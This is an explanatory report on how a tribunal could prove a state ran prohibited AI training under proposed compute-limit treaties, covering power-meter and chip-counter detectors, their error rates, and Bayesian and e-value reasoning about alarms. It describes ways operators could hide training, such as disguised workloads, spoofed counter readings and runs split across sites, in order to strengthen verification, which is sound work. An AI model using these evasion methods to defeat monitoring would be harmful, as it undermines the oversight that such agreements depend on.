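# Evidence and Burden of Proof in Findings of Prohibited AI Training

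## What would have to be proved, and why is the evidence ambiguous?

An international agreement that limits the training of artificial intelligence (AI) would need a way to decide whether somebody has broken it. Developers train the most capable AI models in large data centres, where thousands of specialised chips run a single job for weeks, and researchers have proposed that states cap the size of such jobs. A state accused of exceeding the cap could deny it or say that its chips were being used for something else. Some institution would then have to weigh power readings, computer logs and inspectors' reports to decide the case. Rules on evidence and burden of proof would determine how strong that evidence must be, who has to supply it, and which side loses if it is inconclusive.

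A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run is a computation that adjusts them. The chips run the model on a batch of data, measure how far the output is from the target, work backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error, change the parameters slightly, and start on the next batch. Training also includes later rounds of adjustment, such as fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rates the model's answers and the ratings guide the next adjustment. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs without changing its parameters, as when a chatbot answers a question.

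Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares this count to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's rating in FLOP per second is then the car's speed. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP per second, and drafters measure capacity in H100-equivalents.

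Training and inference consist largely of the same arithmetic, so a chip that does one can do the other. The amount of computation does not distinguish them either. A single answer takes far less computation than a training run, but a widely used model's cumulative inference can exceed its training by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

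### Two model rules

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published a draft agreement to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. One version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a revised text with commentary. The agreement's limits depend on the size of the training run and on whether the model is new. Pre-training is the first, general training of a model. Post-training is everything after that, and also any training of a model that existed before the agreement.

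| Size of run | Pre-training of a new model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Report first, accept monitoring | Report first, accept monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report first, accept monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

The report must contain the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and inspectors get supervised access to the data. In the first version, silence from the inspecting agency for 30 days counts as approval. The revised version requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Both versions also require states to place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, register it and open it to monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the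 ban starts below the scale of training developers had already done.

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, uses a milder rule as his reference case. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run on covered chips that exceeds a set size, and a run of that size would be forbidden unless its owner had declared it and accepted monitoring. Daley does not specify the size. The rule is meant to provide mutual warning while both countries continue developing AI. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would breach MIRI's draft, barring a special exemption, even if its owner had reported every detail, but it could be lawful under Daley's rule. No international limit of either kind is in force.

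### Computation as a stand-in for danger

Both rules count operations, though the drafters are worried about what the trained model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training, and that computation is "an available proxy".

Critics reply that the proxy gets worse every year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take about 4 × 10²² in three years at the low end, or less than 2 × 10²² after one year at the high end. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists further ways around a limit, including letting a model reason for longer at inference, using a stronger model to produce one of similar ability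 that needs less computation, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation of pre-training.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, accepts most of this but responds that states can also lower the threshold and restrict research into more efficient training. If long reasoning during inference becomes dangerous in itself, it may still need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. *Beyond Training* (2026) also lists inference attestation, meaning signed proof of what ran, among the measures best suited to agreements between states. Daley defends verifying training computation in the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and can leave evidence before the model is finished, but he does not expect this approach to last.

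The reply holds for an agreement that allows its limits to be revised, as MIRI's draft does. But each time the limit is lowered, smaller runs become prohibited, and these are harder to pick out from lawful work. The objection also limits what a finding would mean. Proof that a run passed 10²⁴ FLOP is proof of a breach, but only indirect evidence that anyone has built something dangerous.

### Facility F

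Facility F is a hypothetical data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, whose operator runs trained models for paying customers. The host state has registered the site and declared that it is used only for inference. A meter records the site's power draw, and the operator keeps logs of which jobs ran on which chips and when.

Everyone agrees that Facility F exists, so the dispute would be about what its chips are used for. The facility has 625 times the capacity at which registration becomes compulsory, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate an undeclared site of about that size. At full speed, Facility F's chips perform 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Even at a twentieth of that rate, ordinary customer traffic adds up to 10²⁴ FLOP in under a month, so a large total does not prove that prohibited training took place.

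An innocent operator would have reasons to withhold records that could clear it. It has commercial secrets, including its customers' data, its models' parameters and the scheduling methods that keep its costs down. Inspectors might also ask about chip inventories, connections between chips, network traffic and the workload itself. Daley points out that such information also shows how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which facilities support national-security work.

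### The elements of a charge

To find that Facility F had hosted prohibited training, a body would have to accept that a training computation took place there, that it exceeded the limit, that it was undeclared or unauthorised, and that the host state is responsible. The evidence can be insufficient on any of these points.

**A training computation took place.** *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a passive meter outside the chips can detect synchronous training, in which the chips work in sync, inside a workload declared as inference. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because much of it is inference. Each training step starts with a "rollout", in which the model generates answers, and the parameters change only afterwards. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites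 measurements in which rollout took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time of a step. The paper's own tests, with shorter answers, gave 49% and 58%. Rollouts run on the same inference engines that companies use to serve customers.

For much of a reinforcement-learning run, an observer of the chips would correctly see inference. The whole process is training because its outputs feed updates to the model's parameters, and the updated parameters then go back to the chips that generate the next answers. An inspector who cannot trace that return path loses the clearest way to tell training from inference.

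**The run exceeded the limit.** No instrument displays the FLOP count of a run, so somebody has to estimate it. The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, sets out two approaches in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. One starts from the hardware and the other from the model's parameters. In its simplest form, the hardware calculation is

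FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × running time.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using an 8-bit number format and achieving half their peak speed, reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. In the 16-bit format, the same chips run half as fast and need about 14.6 days. An inspector who knows the chips and the hours, but not the format, can therefore misestimate the compute by a factor of two. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that guidelines under the EU's AI Act allow a 30% error in such estimates. With that margin, a run estimated at 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have stayed just under MIRI's limit.

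It is also unclear which computation should count towards a training run's total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard. Estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's AI Act adds fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. *Article II* of MIRI's draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, and it names reinforcement learning. The natural reading includes the rollouts, although the article does not say so explicitly. This matters a good deal because rollouts can consume 70% of the computational resources when answers are long, according to *SortedRL* (2026). The same paper explains that memory speed limits how fast chips generate text more than arithmetic does, so the share of hours spent on rollouts may overstate their share of FLOP.

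Whether a training run is prohibited can also depend on the model's history. MIRI's draft permits a reported run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP if it pre-trains a new model but forbids it if it modifies an existing one, and a power meter cannot distinguish the two.

A developer can also spread one run over several sites. If Facility F and two data centres abroad each performed a third of a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, no single site would have passed the limit. The draft applies its limit to the run as a whole, so splitting the run is no legal defence. But the accuser must then show that the parts belong to the same run, which Daley describes as a problem of accounting and attribution.

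**The run was undeclared or unauthorised.** The body must check the register and also match the entry to what the chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) separates proving that no undeclared workload ran on a cluster from checking that the declared workloads comply with the rules. Facility F could fail on either count, because a job might be missing from the logs or might be listed as inference when it was something else. An accused state could also claim an exemption, since the draft allows special permissions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

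Proving that a declaration was false would not prove that prohibited training took place. Suppose the operator had fine-tuned a customer's model with 10²¹ FLOP. Its declaration that it ran only inference would be false, but the draft lets anyone do a training run of that size without reporting it.

**The state is responsible.** Under *Article IV* of the draft, a state must not conduct runs above the limits or permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do so, so the accuser need not show that a government ordered the run. The state could still dispute whether it "permitted" a run it didn't know about, since a customer might have rented Facility F's chips and disguised the job. A state that discovers such a run must report it and stop it. This lets an honest government correct a violation, but a dishonest one could claim, after being caught, that it hadn't known about the run.

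### Offences that are easier to show

Drafters can avoid much of this difficulty by forbidding something easier to observe. MIRI's draft, for example, forbids unregistered clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Inspectors who find a cluster need only establish its capacity and check the register, without showing what the chips computed. The draft also requires notice before chips are moved, and broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Training runs above 10²² FLOP must be reported, so an accuser who relies on a missing report has to prove only a hundredth of the computation required under the outright ban on pre-training. Daley's rule also relies on a missing declaration, although the accuser would still have to show that the run was large enough to need one.

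The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. That many chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, and few private individuals owned that many in 2025, when they cost about $500,000. A lower limit would leave less room for cheating, but small clusters are hard to find, so a violation that inspectors could easily prove on site might go undiscovered. The same commentary rates sites of 10,000 chips as probably easy to locate, sites of 1,000 as uncertain, and sites of fewer than 100 as seriously difficult.

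MIRI has already had to revise this part of its draft. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an evader who collects thousands of chips in small groups, each below the registration limit, and trains one model across all of them over the internet. The original text prohibited this by treating chips networked for a common workload as one cluster, but if inspectors found one group, its owner could deny any link to the rest. The revised definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, which an inspector can establish without proving a link to other sites. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the evader's costs and multiplies the number of sites by five. These estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to untested scales, so they are a better guide to the direction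 of the effect than to its size.

None of this helps much against Facility F, which is registered. The obvious substitute charge is a false declaration, since the draft lets inspectors use operators' declarations of their workloads. The accuser would only have to show that the chips did something other than what the operator declared. But this is a lesser charge, and careless bookkeeping could produce the same mismatch as a secret training run.

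The draft treats intent differently. It forbids states to seek superintelligence and, as a last resort, allows "protective actions", up to military strikes on AI hardware, against activities aimed at it. Power consumption does not reveal a developer's aim. Under *Article II*, however, development that is unauthorised and breaks the training limits "shall be assumed" to have superintelligence as its aim, and the article provides no way to disprove the assumption. It would also apply to a company that exceeded the limit with a weather model, unless the company had obtained an exemption. Because purpose is then not in dispute, the gravest consequences in the draft depend on whether the run was authorised and on its size, which is an estimate.

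### Standard, burden and error

The standard of proof is how sure a body must be before it accepts a claim, and the burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. Suppose Facility F's meter shows a week of odd readings, and the logs neither explain them nor contradict the declaration. The charge fails if the accuser bears the burden, but the body finds against the host state if the state bears it.

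The duty to produce evidence is separate from the burden of proof. Facility F's operator holds the logs, and an agreement can require it to hand them over even if the accuser has to prove the breach. An agreement can also make the operator bear the consequences of doubt without a finding of breach. MIRI's draft does this by requiring chips to be switched off if inspectors cannot verify their use.

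A test of Facility F can flag permitted activity as a violation (a false alarm) or fail to flag a real violation (a miss). The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted activity that the test flags, and the detection rate is the share of violations that it catches. A test with a 90% detection rate therefore misses one violation in ten.

A false alarm at Facility F could force the operator to open its records to foreign inspectors or stop serving customers, and if the body believed the alarm, the host state could face sanctions or worse. A missed violation leaves someone with a trained model. Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove it had deleted every copy, given that the parameters of the leading openly published models take up only about a terabyte. A higher standard of proof protects more innocent operators but lets more violators go. To reduce both errors, inspectors need tests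 that separate training from inference more reliably.

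## How well can prohibited training be told from permitted work?

The tests researchers have built look for physical traces of training. Inference runs only the forward pass through the model. Training also runs a backward pass, which traces the error to the parameters and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. An optimizer update then adjusts the parameters. Training therefore needs about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that an operator can change when this energy is used but cannot avoid using it without giving up the training.

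An inspector with a power meter cannot apply that ratio directly, because the meter does not show how much text the chips processed. Total energy is also a poor guide to the number of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy used per operation on an NVIDIA A100 chip varied by a factor of about 25, depending on the number format and the data. In the worst case, a power reading could not exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format. (The figure can exceed 1 because chips run faster in some formats than in others.) The bound falls to 0.059 if inspectors can rerun the declared work under known conditions and the strictest further limits apply. If that fraction held for Facility F, the facility could still hide 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days.

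A snapshot of chip activity does not show conclusively whether the work is training either. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and compared their ratios of arithmetic to memory traffic with those of training. About 35% fell within the training range. Prefill, the stage when a language model processes a customer's prompt before generating a response, had ratios especially close to those of training.

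Detectors therefore rely on how the signal changes over time. During the optimizer update, memory speed limits the chip more than arithmetic does, so its current drops briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identify this dip as training's most distinctive feature. In large synchronous runs, the site's power also rises and falls about once a second as thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* draws on published measurements in which computing fills 55–80% of each cycle and power falls by roughly 30% during the exchange. Inference for many customers lacks this regular cycle because requests join and leave the batch at every step.

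### Three detectors

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power consumption. Classifiers had reached 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody had systematically tested them against an operator trying to hide training. Three studies have since reported some figures.

| Study | Sensor | Evidence | Main result | Hardest disguise |
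|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | Counters inside the chip | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | Current probe on the chip's supply cables | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised traces from one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an added rule |
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, October | Power meter for the whole site | Simulated traces | At least 96% detected at 1% false alarms | 87% of runs caught within a day at 0.1% false alarms per run |

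Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, including power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They sampled these once a second, divided them into 30-second stretches, and fitted a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees. On runs held out from the fitting, it detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If inspectors monitored each of Facility F's chips separately at that error rate, and all the work was permitted, about 300 of 10,000 chips would be wrongly flagged in any half-minute. One flagged chip would therefore be very weak evidence of a violation, especially if violations are rare.

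It is unclear how well the 3.06% false-alarm rate would hold at a real site. The paper also reports 100% accuracy on undisguised work. Since false alarms can only come from undisguised work, the two figures presumably rest on different ways of dividing the data. The paper lists inference for many simultaneous users among the gaps in its tests, and that is Facility F's only business.

Rahman and Tajdari tried to disguise 421 of the 867 training runs as something else. They worked in five rounds, improving the detector after each, and ended with 20 families of disguise. The detector was right 92.2% of the time on average against a family left out of the fitting data. The range of 43–87% comes from disguises that they designed with knowledge of an earlier detector's inner workings. Once they added examples of a disguise to the fitting data, the detector caught it every time. Its performance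 depends heavily on whether inspectors have anticipated the method, so a rate measured on known disguises is a poor guide to how well it would detect a new one. Disguised runs that used several chips were the easiest to detect, with at least 99.6% caught. This is encouraging, since large runs need many chips, but the largest machine in the study had only eight.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured from outside the chip, clamping a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 and recording five-second traces at ten million samples a second. The ordinary traces cover 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The classifier sorted traces from models absent from its fitting data into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training made up 55% of the collection, so labelling every trace "training" would have scored 55%. The 97% figure reflects both misses and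 false alarms and depends on the mix of traces, so it does not imply a false-alarm rate of 3%. The inference traces cover only prompt processing, not the token-by-token generation that follows in a chatbot.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises, fitting the classifier to three at a time and testing it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises and 48–88% under the other. Adding a rule that searches for the dip that accompanies an optimizer update raised detection under that disguise to at least 98%. They set the rule's threshold so that it caused no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, so its false-alarm rate at other sites has not been established.

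*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* examines a whole facility, where one meter records the combined draw of many chips. Its authors simulated a site where one job used nine tenths of the peak AI power while small training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background. The main job was training in some traces and inference in others. In a real run, slow or overheated chips make the beat in the power draw drift, so the authors used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a signal as its frequency changes. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a constant beat, but only 23% when the beat drifted by 0.4 cycles per second. The tracking method still detected 96% under the largest drift in the study.

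The false-alarm rate of 1% applies to a single five-minute observation. With 288 observations a day, an innocent Facility F would set off about three alarms daily. A second test combines these observations to reach a verdict on a whole run. It was designed to raise a false alarm in no more than one innocent run in a thousand, and it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. The strongest disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute observations, but the combined test caught 44% of runs using this disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining 13% would have escaped this test however long it ran, because the evidence against them did not grow on average.

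Hiding a training run also makes it less efficient. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28–69% on the models for which they report the slowdown. The strongest disguise against the facility meter did not slow the chips, but in a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, it increased the computation needed to reach the same quality by 93%, or by 81% with tuned training settings. An increase of that size would nearly double the time inspectors have to catch the run, but nobody has shown that it is as large for the models an agreement would cover.

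### What an alarm establishes

An alarm from the facility meter establishes only that the site's power followed a persistent beat of the kind that training produces. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tested three classifiers on five simulated loads that train no model. Each classifier had separated simulated training from inference without error, but all three flagged every one of the five loads in at least 97% of traces. The loads included inference on requests that arrived at regular intervals, an ordinary program with a repeating cycle, and a control loop that regulates power in the hardware.

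Facility F could meet such conditions without breaking any rule. A customer might order a bulk evaluation of a model, in which the chips repeat the same passes in step, or the operator might set aside a group of servers for reading prompts. The authors think either could produce a training-like cycle. They also measured a beat of 0.31–0.45 cycles per second in a real A100, caused by the card's own power management whenever the load varied. This should matter less at a large site because, unlike the chips in a training run, the control loops of separate cards are not synchronized. Inspectors could list each facility's known beats and discount them, as gravitational-wave astronomers do with noise from their instruments. However, they would need access to the hardware to compile the list, and they could no longer rely on the detector at any frequency on it.

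One of the five loads ran every step of training and then discarded the new parameters. It draws power exactly as training does, so no analysis of the power trace can distinguish the two, at any sampling rate. An operator who claimed to have discarded the results would need other evidence to support that defence.

Permitted training causes a similar problem, because the tracker would detect the beat of a small, lawful fine-tuning job as well as that of a banned run. Inspectors would have to estimate the run's size from total energy use, which bounds it only weakly. The alarm is therefore some evidence that training took place, but it does not show how large the run was or whether it was authorised.

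Detectors that use probes on individual chips can also mistake permitted work for training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, repeated Gargiulo and Kulp's design on the same chip model with 300 new traces. The replica scored 0.933 and the original 0.955 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Kimpson then applied the detectors to separate recordings of permitted work. The replica flagged all of the prompt reading as training, and so did the version that Gargiulo and Kulp had fitted to disguised training. Their version fitted without disguised examples flagged 2.4% of the prompt reading, but it completely missed one of Kimpson's disguised runs, which their other version caught.

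The step that improved detection of disguised training may also have made the detector flag prompt reading, a routine part of inference, as training. The headline accuracy of 97% did not reveal this possible fault. The evidence for it is thin, since Kimpson had only one 14-minute recording of prompt reading, by one small model, and used a different sampling rate from the original study. But every customer request to Facility F begins with a prompt, so a detector with this fault would raise false alarms for much of the working day.

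### Checking against declared work

Kimpson proposes checking whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. Inspectors first record the chip's current during that work, then flag any later activity that does not resemble those recordings. They need no examples of hidden training to build the detector. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, this check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, with a median delay of three seconds.

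The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The monitor raised no alarms during declared inference, but that test lasted only 28 minutes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour. Kimpson also did not test the monitor against the disguise that had most reduced detection in the earlier studies, or against an operator who adapted to the new check.

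An alarm from this monitor indicates undeclared work. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI computation, and the strength of the signal did not distinguish such work from training. For Facility F, an alarm would support the lesser charge of a false declaration. Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation, such as an error or a necessary change of plan.

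The check's accuracy depends on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of them, the monitor flagged all prompt reading, an error inspectors would notice. If training contaminates the recordings, the monitor can miss later training without flagging declared work, so inspectors would see no sign of a problem. They would have to witness the recording and periodically test the monitor with known training work. They would also need several recording sessions, because a monitor using a reference from a single day flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. Kimpson used only one model, whereas Facility F's customers use many under changing traffic, and it is unknown how large a reference that would require.

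### Who controls the sensor

The operator's own software reports the readings from the counters that Rahman and Tajdari used. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a dishonest operator could invent readings or replay old ones, and that no improvement to the classifier would prevent this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the chips' existing performance counters as debugging tools that anyone who controls the firmware can access.

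Rahman and Tajdari accept the problem and say that, to fix it, the hardware must protect the path by which the monitor reads the counters, sign the data sent to the inspectors, and confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues write that tamper-resistant read paths and verified monitoring firmware do not yet exist. The 98.2% accuracy therefore applies to untampered readings, and an accuser who relied on it against a state would first have to show that nobody had tampered with the readings.

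A separate meter can provide a partial check. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer and compared the chip's reported power with readings from a metering plug at the wall. For ordinary work, the two readings rose and fell closely together. Some of the disguises made the computer's main processor work much harder, and the wall plug recorded this extra load but the chip's counters did not.

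Sensors that inspectors own do not rely on the operator's software, but they require physical access. A current probe has to sit on the supply cables of each chip or group of chips. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that this would probably mean continuous on-site monitoring and protection for the probes. A facility meter is less intrusive because inspectors could clamp it to an incoming cable. In simulation, it needed at least two samples per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With a full second of averaging, detection fell to 32%.

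Large training runs cause swings in power demand on the electricity grid, and operators may install equipment to smooth them for reasons unrelated to an agreement. The smoothing weakens the beat that the detector needs, so inspectors may need to move the facility meter further inside, between that equipment and the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes another kind of outside sensor, a gateway device that both sides trust, with taps that capture network traffic for later checking. The design is still schematic. Capturing traffic also brings inspectors closer to customers' data than reading a power meter does, which gives the host state a stronger reason to object.

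### What a measured test would add

No study has measured a large training run with an outside meter. Gargiulo and Kulp, and later Kimpson, each recorded a single H200, hosted by the same company. Rahman and Tajdari used more varied hardware, but never more than one machine. All the facility results come from simulation. The simulated training follows published figures for data-centre power, but the researchers who compiled them could not check their model in detail because companies keep such measurements to themselves. The simulated inference has weaker support because *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* built its own simulation and has not compared it with real traces.

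Single-card measurements cannot fill this gap. On one A100, the once-a-second beat changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts, because the card had no others to wait for. The deep swings used by the facility detector arise when many chips synchronise. A test with many chips, recorded simultaneously inside the machines and at an outside meter, would show whether the beat is still measurable after passing through the site's power equipment. The researchers plan such a study but do not yet have the hardware.

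For a body judging a state, recordings of permitted work would matter at least as much. Recording weeks of real customer traffic, including batch jobs and prompt reading, would give a false-alarm rate for facilities like the accused one. It would also show whether false alarms cluster. The combined test for a whole run assumes they don't, and a background job producing the same misleading beat for weeks would violate that assumption.

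Such a test should also include reinforcement learning, the type of training that most resembles inference. None of these studies lists it among its training workloads, so the published detection rates apply only to pre-training and conventional fine-tuning. Nobody has yet reported how often these detectors would catch reinforcement learning.

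## How likely is a violation after an alarm?

Detection and false-alarm rates describe how a test performs when somebody already knows the truth. A body judging Facility F starts from the other end. It knows that a test raised an alarm, and it wants to know how likely a violation is. The answer also depends on the base rate, which is how common violations are among the cases tested. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, combines the two:

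odds of a violation after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the alarm is with a violation than without one. For a test that either raises an alarm or doesn't, it is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 monitored cases is a violation, so the odds before any test are 1 to 999. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which reads the counters inside each chip, detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work, giving a likelihood ratio of about 32. An alarm therefore raises the odds to about 32 to 999, a probability of 3.1%. Out of 100,000 cases, the classifier would flag 99 of the 100 violations and 3,057 of the 99,900 innocent cases, so about 3.1% of the flagged cases would be violations.

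The facility-meter test in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* caught 87% of training runs under the strongest disguise within a day, with an intended false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At those rates, an alarm is 870 times as likely when there is a violation as when there isn't. If 0.1% of cases are violations, the chance of a violation after an alarm is 47%. If 10% are, it is 99%.

These calculations don't account for the different units the two tests use. Rahman and Tajdari's rates apply to half-minute stretches of activity, while the facility rates apply to a day at a whole site. A base rate has to use the same unit as the test, because one violation in 1,000 sites is very different from one in 1,000 half-minutes.

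Rahman and Tajdari also report that 97.4% of their classifier's alarms were correct. That figure is consistent with the 3.1% above, because a little over half of the stretches they tested must have been training. An accuser who quoted the 97.4% against Facility F would be assuming the same base rate there. The classifier also gives each stretch a probability of training. Rahman and Tajdari weighted training and other work equally when they fitted it, so if only 1 in 1,000 stretches were training, an output of 97% would correspond to a probability of only about 3%.

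When violations are rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. If the facility test caught every disguised run, the chance of a violation after an alarm would rise from 47% to 50%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it from 47% to 64%. The false-alarm rate is also hard to measure. The results from 2,000 simulated innocent days are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.44%, which would put the chance of a violation after an alarm anywhere from 64% down to 17%.

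### Two alarms, one cause

Suppose both tests flag Facility F. If their errors are independent, an innocent site that sets off one test is no more likely than any other innocent site to set off the second, and the body can multiply the likelihood ratios. The combined ratio is about 28,000, which raises the chance of a violation to 97%.

But one innocent workload might set off both tests. A customer's bulk evaluation job could produce chip-counter readings that resemble those from training, and also a training-like beat at the meter. Suppose the meter test raises an alarm in half the cases where the counters give a false alarm. Both tests then flag 1.53% of innocent cases, the combined likelihood ratio is only 56, and the chance of a violation is about 5%.

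| Alarm | Likelihood ratio | Chance if 1 in 1,000 cases is a violation | Chance if 1 in 10 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counters only | 32 | 3.1% | 78% |
| Facility meter only | 870 | 47% | 99% |
| Both, independent errors | 28,000 | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| Both, with the shared innocent cause | 56 | 5% | 86% |

The last row implies that the meter test's false-alarm rate is at least 1.53%, about fifteen times the intended 0.1%. A real site could have a rate this high, because the simulated innocent days did not include such a job. If the 0.1% rate did hold at Facility F, the worst case would be that the counters also gave an alarm every time the meter gave a false one. The chance of a violation would then be 46%, and the counters would add no evidence beyond the meter's alarm.

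Pieces of evidence count for more when they have different causes. A second power meter would respond to the same regular pattern in power use as the first, so its alarm would add little. Network traffic is more useful because a training run, unlike an evaluation job, has to send updated parameters back to the chips.

### Evidence that builds up over days

The facility tracker's false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window means about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. If the windows are independent, the site has about a 6% chance of a day without one. An inspector who watches until an alarm occurs will therefore nearly always have something to report, even at an innocent site.

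Statisticians know this problem from laboratory research. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing unusual is going on, and researchers often treat a value below 0.05 as a finding. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) describes a researcher who recalculates the p-value after every few subjects and stops once it is low enough. This researcher will typically reach a false finding eventually, even if every calculation is correct.

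One remedy is to fix the observation period in advance and count the alarms. If the windows are independent, an innocent site would reach ten alarms in a day less than once in 1,000 days, so ten could serve as the limit. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tried such a rule, which raised two false alarms in 2,000 innocent days but caught fewer disguised runs than the study's main test. A fixed period also prevents the inspector from stopping early when the evidence is strong or adding a day when it is borderline.

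The main test is anytime-valid, which means that its false-alarm rate holds whenever the inspector chooses to stop. It has four steps:

1. The tracker scores a five-minute window by how clearly a steady or slowly drifting beat stands out in the power signal.
2. The test compares the score with those of 5,000 innocent windows. It counts how many scored at least as high, adds one, and divides by 5,001. The result is a p-value. If 50 innocent windows scored as high, p is about 0.01.
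3. It converts the p-value into an e-value with the formula e = 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, 0.25 gives 1, and 1 gives 0.5.
4. It multiplies the e-values of all the windows so far and raises an alarm when the product passes 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate the inspectors will tolerate. For a rate of 0.1%, the product must pass 1,000.

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the site is innocent. The formula in step 3 qualifies because the p-values of innocent windows are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 1/(2√p) averages exactly 1 over that range.

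*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes such tests as a series of bets. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and, in each window, stakes all the money they have against the claim that the site is innocent. Each e-value is the factor by which the sceptic's money grows or shrinks. If the site is innocent, the bets are fair at best, so the sceptic cannot expect to finish with more than one unit, whatever the stopping rule. The chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, a limit called Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, a sceptic who stopped on reaching 1,000 units would expect a profit.

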